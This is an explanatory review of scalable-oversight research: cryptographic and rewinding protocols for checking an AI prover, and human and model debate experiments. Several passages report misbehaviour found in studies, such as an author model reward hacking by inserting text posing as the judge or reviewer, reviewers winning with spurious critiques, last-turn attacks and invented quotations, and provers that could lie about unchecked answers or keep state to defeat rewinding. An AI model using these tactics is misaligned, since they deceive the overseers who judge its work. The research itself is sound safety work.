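A prover that heard which answers the judge was going to check could give the true ones there and lie about the rest. The simplest protocol from Chen and colleagues prevents this with a fingerprint, as in refereed delegation:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question for a person along with its answer. It sends the judge only a hash of the list.
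2. The prover shows that it knows a list with this fingerprint that leads to the claimed result. For this it uses a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, which takes far less time to check than the computation takes to run.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them with evidence that they belong to the fingerprint.
4. The judge puts those questions to people and accepts the result if all the answers match.

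With ε = 1/8, people answer 16 questions. A false claim passes at most half the time, and the judge can lower this rate by repeating the procedure.

This guarantee holds only if the prover can't find two lists with the same fingerprint. That is a standard assumption in cryptography, but here a powerful AI system would gain from breaking it. Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that work even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but in these the judge's computing time grows with the number of human answers. If some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, the number of human judgements also grows, roughly in proportion to the number of layers of such questions.

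Their fourth protocol doesn't need robustness and consults the black box only once. It works when the black box is a low-degree polynomial, because the judge can then check it at a random point like any other step. A database can be put into this form, but as far as anyone knows, human judgement can't.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, replace the fingerprint with a saved copy of the prover. Barnes and colleagues used saved copies to stop a debater from changing what its words meant. Here a saved copy stops the prover from changing its transcript:

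1. The prover computes the complete transcript and encodes it with an error-correcting code. Any two different transcripts then have encodings that differ in many places. The prover keeps this long message to itself, and the judge's software saves the prover's state.
2. The software asks for single symbols of the message and restores the saved state before each request. From these symbols it checks that the transcript follows from the listed human answers and ends in the claimed result.
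3. The software picks about 1.8/ε of the human questions at random and recovers the listed answers from the encoding, again with the prover's help.
4. People answer those questions, and the judge accepts if all the answers match.

After each restore, the prover has no memory of the judge's other requests. Its reply can depend only on what had happened by the time it computed the message, so it has no advantage over a prover that wrote the message down in advance.

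With ε = 1/8, one run takes 15 human judgements, and a false claim passes at most a third of the time. Thirteen runs, with 195 judgements in all, bring this below one in a million. If the computation has S steps, and the input and the result together are n bits long, the costs of one run are as follows, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors:

| Cost | Grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Prover's computing time | n + S + 1/ε |
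| Human judgements | 1/ε |
| Judge's computing time | n + 1/ε |
| Bits the prover and judge exchange | 1/ε |
| Preparation, once for each computation | n + S |

The prover therefore does little more than a constant multiple of the work needed to run the computation, and the judge's work during the check hardly depends on the computation's length.

This protocol needs no cryptography and holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI systems are starting to test cryptographic assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would lead to a much faster attack on a widely used type of encryption based on elliptic curves.

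Rewinding can also reduce the prover's work. Guan and colleagues took Flock, an existing system for proving the results of ordinary computations, and replaced its cryptographic fingerprints with rewinding. The prover ran about twice as fast. It no longer had to hash its messages, and it could leave parts of them unfinished until the judge asked for them. It could also run at a lower security level, because a cheating prover gets one attempt in each run instead of retrying in private until it succeeds.

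The guarantee fails if the prover can store information anywhere that the restore doesn't reset. Developers would have to run the prover on a machine they control and block its access to outside storage. The compute estimates also leave out saving and restoring, although each restore of a real model requires copying its state.

### Sixty-seven million votes on one digit

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a task based on the 2018 debate experiment with handwritten digits. Their black box was a small image classifier that predicts the digit from only six bright pixels of an image. It is right 59.4% of the time on random sets of six pixels. The computation runs the classifier on many such sets from one image and accepts a proposed digit if more than half of the predictions match it.

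They ran it on 50 images, with between 2^8 (256) and 2^26 (about 67 million) guesses per image. The typical computation was robust to errors in about 31% of the guesses at every size. The number of queries the judge made to the classifier therefore hardly changed, with a median of about 76 and a range of 74 to 80 across the sizes. That many queries kept the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. With ε = 1/8, the same certainty would take 213 queries.

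At the largest size, the judge made 80 queries and the computation itself made 67 million, about 840,000 times as many. If each query took a person one minute, the judge's queries would take an hour and 20 minutes, and the computation's would take about 128 years without a break.

The saving in computing time was smaller. The judge's software was faster than running the computation only from about seven million guesses upward, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation. But the classifier's guesses came from a table prepared in advance, which made running the computation unusually fast. With a slow black box, the judge would start to save time at a much smaller size.

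The experiment shows that the protocol runs and that its costs grow as the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence about oversight:

- **The task didn't need a prover.** A judge could estimate a majority vote alone by sampling about as many guesses as the protocol does. The protocol is useful for computations that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions, and the experiment had neither.
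- **The images were favourable.** Guan and colleagues used only images for which the smallest computation accepted the right digit and was robust to errors in at least an eighth of the guesses.
- **Nobody chose the pixels to mislead.** They were random, whereas in the 2018 experiment competing debaters picked them.

Chen and colleagues had already named the more important test, which is to find out how many realistic oversight tasks are robust at all.

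### What the judge must have before the check

Sampling needs no opponent, and the prover has to send much less than in full-transcript debate. But the prover must still work through every step of the argument, so an argument with 10^30 steps remains infeasible. Of these approaches, only recursive debate tries to avoid that work.

However, an honest author's occasional mistakes matter less with random checks than with an opponent. In a full-transcript debate about the 1,000 complaints, an honest author that predicts each human answer with 99.9% accuracy will probably make a mistake that lets the reviewer win. With 15 random checks, an equally accurate prover passes 98.5% of the time, and because the computation is robust, its few mistakes don't change the result. Random selection also prevents anyone from steering the judge towards a question that people tend to get wrong.

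In exchange, the judge needs a full description of the computation before the check begins. In the rewinding protocol, preparing this description takes about as long as running the computation once. The extra work is small if a company applies the same procedure to its complaints every month and can reuse the description, but not if every argument is new. A procedure with a short description, such as one that repeats the same few operations, doesn't need this preparation.

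Nobody can write down the procedure for much of the work that people want AI systems to do. Chen and colleagues leave this case as an open problem. Full-transcript debate partly covers it by letting the author propose a plan, which the judge accepts only if every step holds up. But the conclusion then depends on every step, so a single false step can overturn it, and random checks will probably miss that step.

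Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, describe a method that needs neither an opponent nor robustness. The black box attaches a digital signature to every answer it gives. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so the prover can show that all the black box's answers are genuine, along with showing that the mechanical lines are correct, and the judge doesn't have to sample any answers. Whoever holds the signing key must sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret. This could work well for a database or a laboratory instrument. But if the black box is a person, they have to make every judgement themselves before signing it, and oversight was supposed to save that work.

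## What experiments with people and models show

A direct test would use the same questions, debaters and judges in both recursive and full-transcript debates. Researchers would record how often the judge was right, how long each verdict took and how much the debaters wrote. Some questions would have to require arguments long enough to hide a flaw, because in theory those are the questions on which the formats should differ.

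The test would have to be fairly large. If judges are right 80% of the time in one format and 85% in the other, researchers would need about 900 verdicts per format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the ten minutes per verdict that Barnes and colleagues allowed, that is about 150 hours of judging per format.

None of the following studies compares recursive debate with complete written arguments. Most test whether a judge decides better after hearing an opponent's objections, which are part of both formats. In a typical experiment, the judge reads the entire debate of a few hundred words, but doesn't get a complete argument, with the case broken down into steps to check one by one. The debaters also don't narrow the dispute to one claim, unlike those in the 2019 physics debates.

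### Six pixels and a hidden story

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier like the one in the rewinding experiment. Two debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. When the debaters chose the pixels the judge saw, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

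The judge decided from a tiny part of the evidence, as at the end of a recursive debate. But a debater could only choose which pixels to show, not lie about them, and there was no argument to split or hidden flaw to find.

Many debate experiments with language use reading comprehension to give the debaters an advantage over the judge. In the set-up Julian Michael describes in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't, and they can show the judge certified quotations from it. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

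Parrish and colleagues tried this kind of task in 2022 with human debaters and judges, and found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues had more success a year later in *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate worked in that study with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 as the debater. Many of the judges' mistakes in the human consultancies happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*), which an opponent could have quoted.

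In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker model judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

A certified quotation is close to a step that a human can judge, because the judge can rely on it without knowing the rest of the story. But the judge's difficulty was artificial, because someone reading 240 words a minute could finish the longest of these stories in about 33 minutes. The debaters also knew where the evidence was, so these experiments couldn't show what happens when neither side can find the flaw.

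### One transcript without a tree

In 2023, Anthropic described a debate design that differed from both formats. The debate takes place in a single running transcript, without a tree of subclaims, and the judge evaluates the entire argument instead of focusing on one crux (the point that decides the dispute). Anthropic expected this to make the process less brittle, but some questions would take an extreme amount of effort to resolve, and others might be impossible.

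A judge who reads the whole argument can recover from a mistake about one point, unlike a judge who rules only on the crux. But reading everything takes more work as the argument gets longer, a problem both main formats avoid.

It also lets a debate end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. This was meant to reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments, since the judge wouldn't have to pick a winner. Barnes's objection to draws applies here too, because a dishonest debater may be satisfied with preventing a verdict.

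The experiment published with this design was much simpler. Models based on Claude 2 wrote one statement for each of two answers about a hidden passage, without seeing the opposing statement. Anthropic trained the debater to convince the judge and trained the judge to recognise the right answer. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%, so the statements added about 6 points before training and 11 afterwards. Making the debater stronger had no clear effect on accuracy. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from the judge's training, and the experiment doesn't test how the design would handle a long exchange.

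Arnesen, Rein and Michael then reported a clearer effect from training the debaters, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They too used reading-comprehension questions and assigned half of the arguments to the wrong answer.

### Six hundred words for a human judge

Debate helped less consistently when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), debate without such a text didn't reliably beat asking the judge directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested the same situation with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

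They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Participants chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five experiments:

| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
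|---|---|---|
| Read a debate about the claim | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then judged a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and took a weighted vote in a group | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows are statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related claims, but their test doesn't support this.

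Even the clear result is modest. Participants who read a debate started with accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than those who questioned an adviser. More than four in ten were still wrong after the debate. The debates took little time because they were short (a person can read 600 words in two and a half minutes), not because the debaters had narrowed a long argument.

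Reading the debates had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Developers therefore can't assume that a format that helps people will help a model judging in their place, especially when the model already knows most of the answers.

Adding more model judges didn't significantly improve accuracy either. When copies of the same model discussed a debate, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. The opposite happened when the group contained different models.

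### How much the objection contributes

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debates about code and logic problems in which the judge could see the whole problem, so the reviewer had no hidden information to offer. They found that debate helped only if the reviewer was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the position the reviewer took in its first turn. Further replies did not change the judge's accuracy.

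The judge also had to be capable enough to use the objection. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers report improvements when, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. Some judges that didn't improve summarised the reviewer's reasoning instead of engaging with it.

This fits full-transcript debate's assumption that the reviewer can find the faulty step. It is weaker evidence against long recursive debates, because the extra turns in these experiments were replies to an objection and didn't split a claim into smaller ones.

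Researchers at Arcadia Alignment measured whether the author's solution is right, which is closer to what training is supposed to achieve. They took 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker model scored the resulting debates. The researchers could then simulate an author that picks the solutions most likely to win, and a reviewer that picks the most damaging critiques.

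On the programming problems, an author that picked the solutions the judge liked best became less accurate. Adding a reviewer largely fixed this. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but made results worse on formal mathematics, where giving the author more time to think worked better than debate. Having the reviewer pick its strongest critiques rather than ordinary ones made no measurable difference.

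Arcadia Alignment also noticed that the reviewer often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, because it had no private space to think. By then, the judge was suspicious of it. A full-transcript debate should avoid this problem because the reviewer has to search for flaws first and then name only one line.

Testing recursive debate the same way would be expensive. The 52,500 model calls already cost about $500 per problem, and one more round with 20 options would raise that to about $10,000. The group wants its next tests to include protocols that reward the debaters for splitting a problem into simpler subclaims.

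### Training against a judge that can be fooled

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used competition-style mathematics problems to study how models learn to exploit a judge during training. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a weaker one, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. In the baseline, an author model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, a reviewer trained from the same model criticised the solution before the judge decided, and was rewarded if the judge rejected it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

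Without a reviewer, the author learned to fool the judge by adding passages to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a reviewer. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of solutions contained such passages, and by 60% of the way through, almost all did. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The author's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking.

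With a reviewer, accuracy levelled off instead of falling. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers trained the author on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers.

Two percentage points is a small improvement, and it comes from four training runs with a reviewer and three without. The paper reports a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, but Kenton and colleagues admit that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and need a method that stays accurate if they train too long.

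The reviewer also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the reviewer still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. They worry that the word limit may keep the reviewer from explaining a subtle mistake.

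The judge did worse in a similar experiment from July 2026. According to Kenton and colleagues, the author's accuracy rose, but the reviewer won with spurious critiques. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and tried two judges, a much smaller Llama model and the Qwen model itself. With the Llama judge, the author improved more than it did without a reviewer, but less than with training on the correct answers. With the stronger Qwen judge, which was almost always right at the start, the methods differed little.

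In the longer debates, both judges rejected more and more correct solutions. The reviewer learned to say at first that the solution looked right and then attack it in the final turn, when the author could no longer answer. The author kept improving anyway, apparently because correct solutions were still more likely to be accepted. These results come from a single random seed, so another run might differ.

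In both training experiments, the reviewer spoke last, and the judge read a free-form critique and decided whether the whole solution was right. The reviewer could therefore win by sounding convincing without identifying a wrong step. The reviewer also speaks last in a full-transcript debate, but there the judge redoes the disputed step and can ignore how forcefully the reviewer objects.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a reviewer that lies because developers would keep only the author's first answer after training. A reviewer that attacks everything forces the author to make that answer as convincing as possible. They also expect models to judge, while people write the rules and audit the results. This would save a lot of human time, but their experiment can't show how much time a human judge would need or how accurate one would be.

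Results differ on whether the reviewer needs training. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from optimising the reviewer, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that debates against a fixed reviewer did no better than the baseline. One explanation is that Arcadia's simulated author could choose only among solutions it had already written. An author in training can learn a new trick on one problem and use it on the next, so a reviewer that never changes may become unable to counter it.

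Both teams also tested letting the author reply to the reviewer. Kenton and colleagues saw no advantage from replies with their usual judge. They then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the reviewer invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the author reply raised accuracy almost to the level the usual judge had reached without a reply. A reply may therefore be useful mainly when the judge can't check an objection alone.

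### Solutions in numbered steps

Kenton and colleagues also tested a format that resembles half of a full-transcript debate, with an author but no reviewer. They told the author to write its solution in numbered steps, each under a character limit, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format diverted the model's effort from the mathematics.

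This is a warning that writing checkable steps has a drawback for the author, but it isn't a test of full-transcript debate, because nobody pointed to a wrong step and the judge still had to decide whether the final answer was right.

That rule makes the judge's job harder in their debates as well. Even if the reviewer correctly shows that one step in a solution is false, the final answer may still be right by luck or for another reason, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself. In a full-transcript debate, the false step is enough to decide the outcome. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that judging only final answers removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

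Training on mathematical proofs comes closer to that rule. Li and colleagues point to large-scale work in which one model criticises a written proof and another criticises the critique. The critic can search the proof, but the proof may leave out steps that a lay judge would need. The experiment on rewinding used a record of every step, but it had no opponent.

### A first attempt at prover-estimator debate

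In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, the recursive protocol in which one debater splits a claim into parts and the other gives each part a probability. They describe their study as the first complete test of the protocol. Every debate was about whether a proposed answer to a question about a long passage was correct. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged the last subclaim by majority vote over several checks.

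Both debaters began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth, for up to 100 batches. They scored the estimator by squaring the difference between its probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

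Neither debater learned much. The estimator's score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Models with three billion and eight billion parameters also failed to learn, although training the larger one took four days.

A sample debate suggests why. The prover's subclaims were barely relevant to the claims they were supposed to support, so a correct verdict on the last subclaim was almost no evidence about whether the original answer was right. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

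Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not just due to scale, because incentives that favour honesty in theory may not produce it when models learn by gradual adjustment. Their experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion, though they may be right. The models were very small for the task and couldn't reliably produce a sensible split, which the theory assumes they can do. The estimator also learned from the correct verdicts on subclaims, whereas the protocol rewards it with whatever the prover loses. A larger model trained on the actual rewards might behave differently.

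The experiment also didn't test the protocol's main purpose. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computing power and didn't measure whether a dishonest prover could hide a flaw. They planned a comparison with ordinary recursive debate but report no results for it. They propose first making the final verdicts reliable, collecting sensible splits, and training the estimator on those splits before the two debaters compete. After that, they would test the protocol on deep arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.
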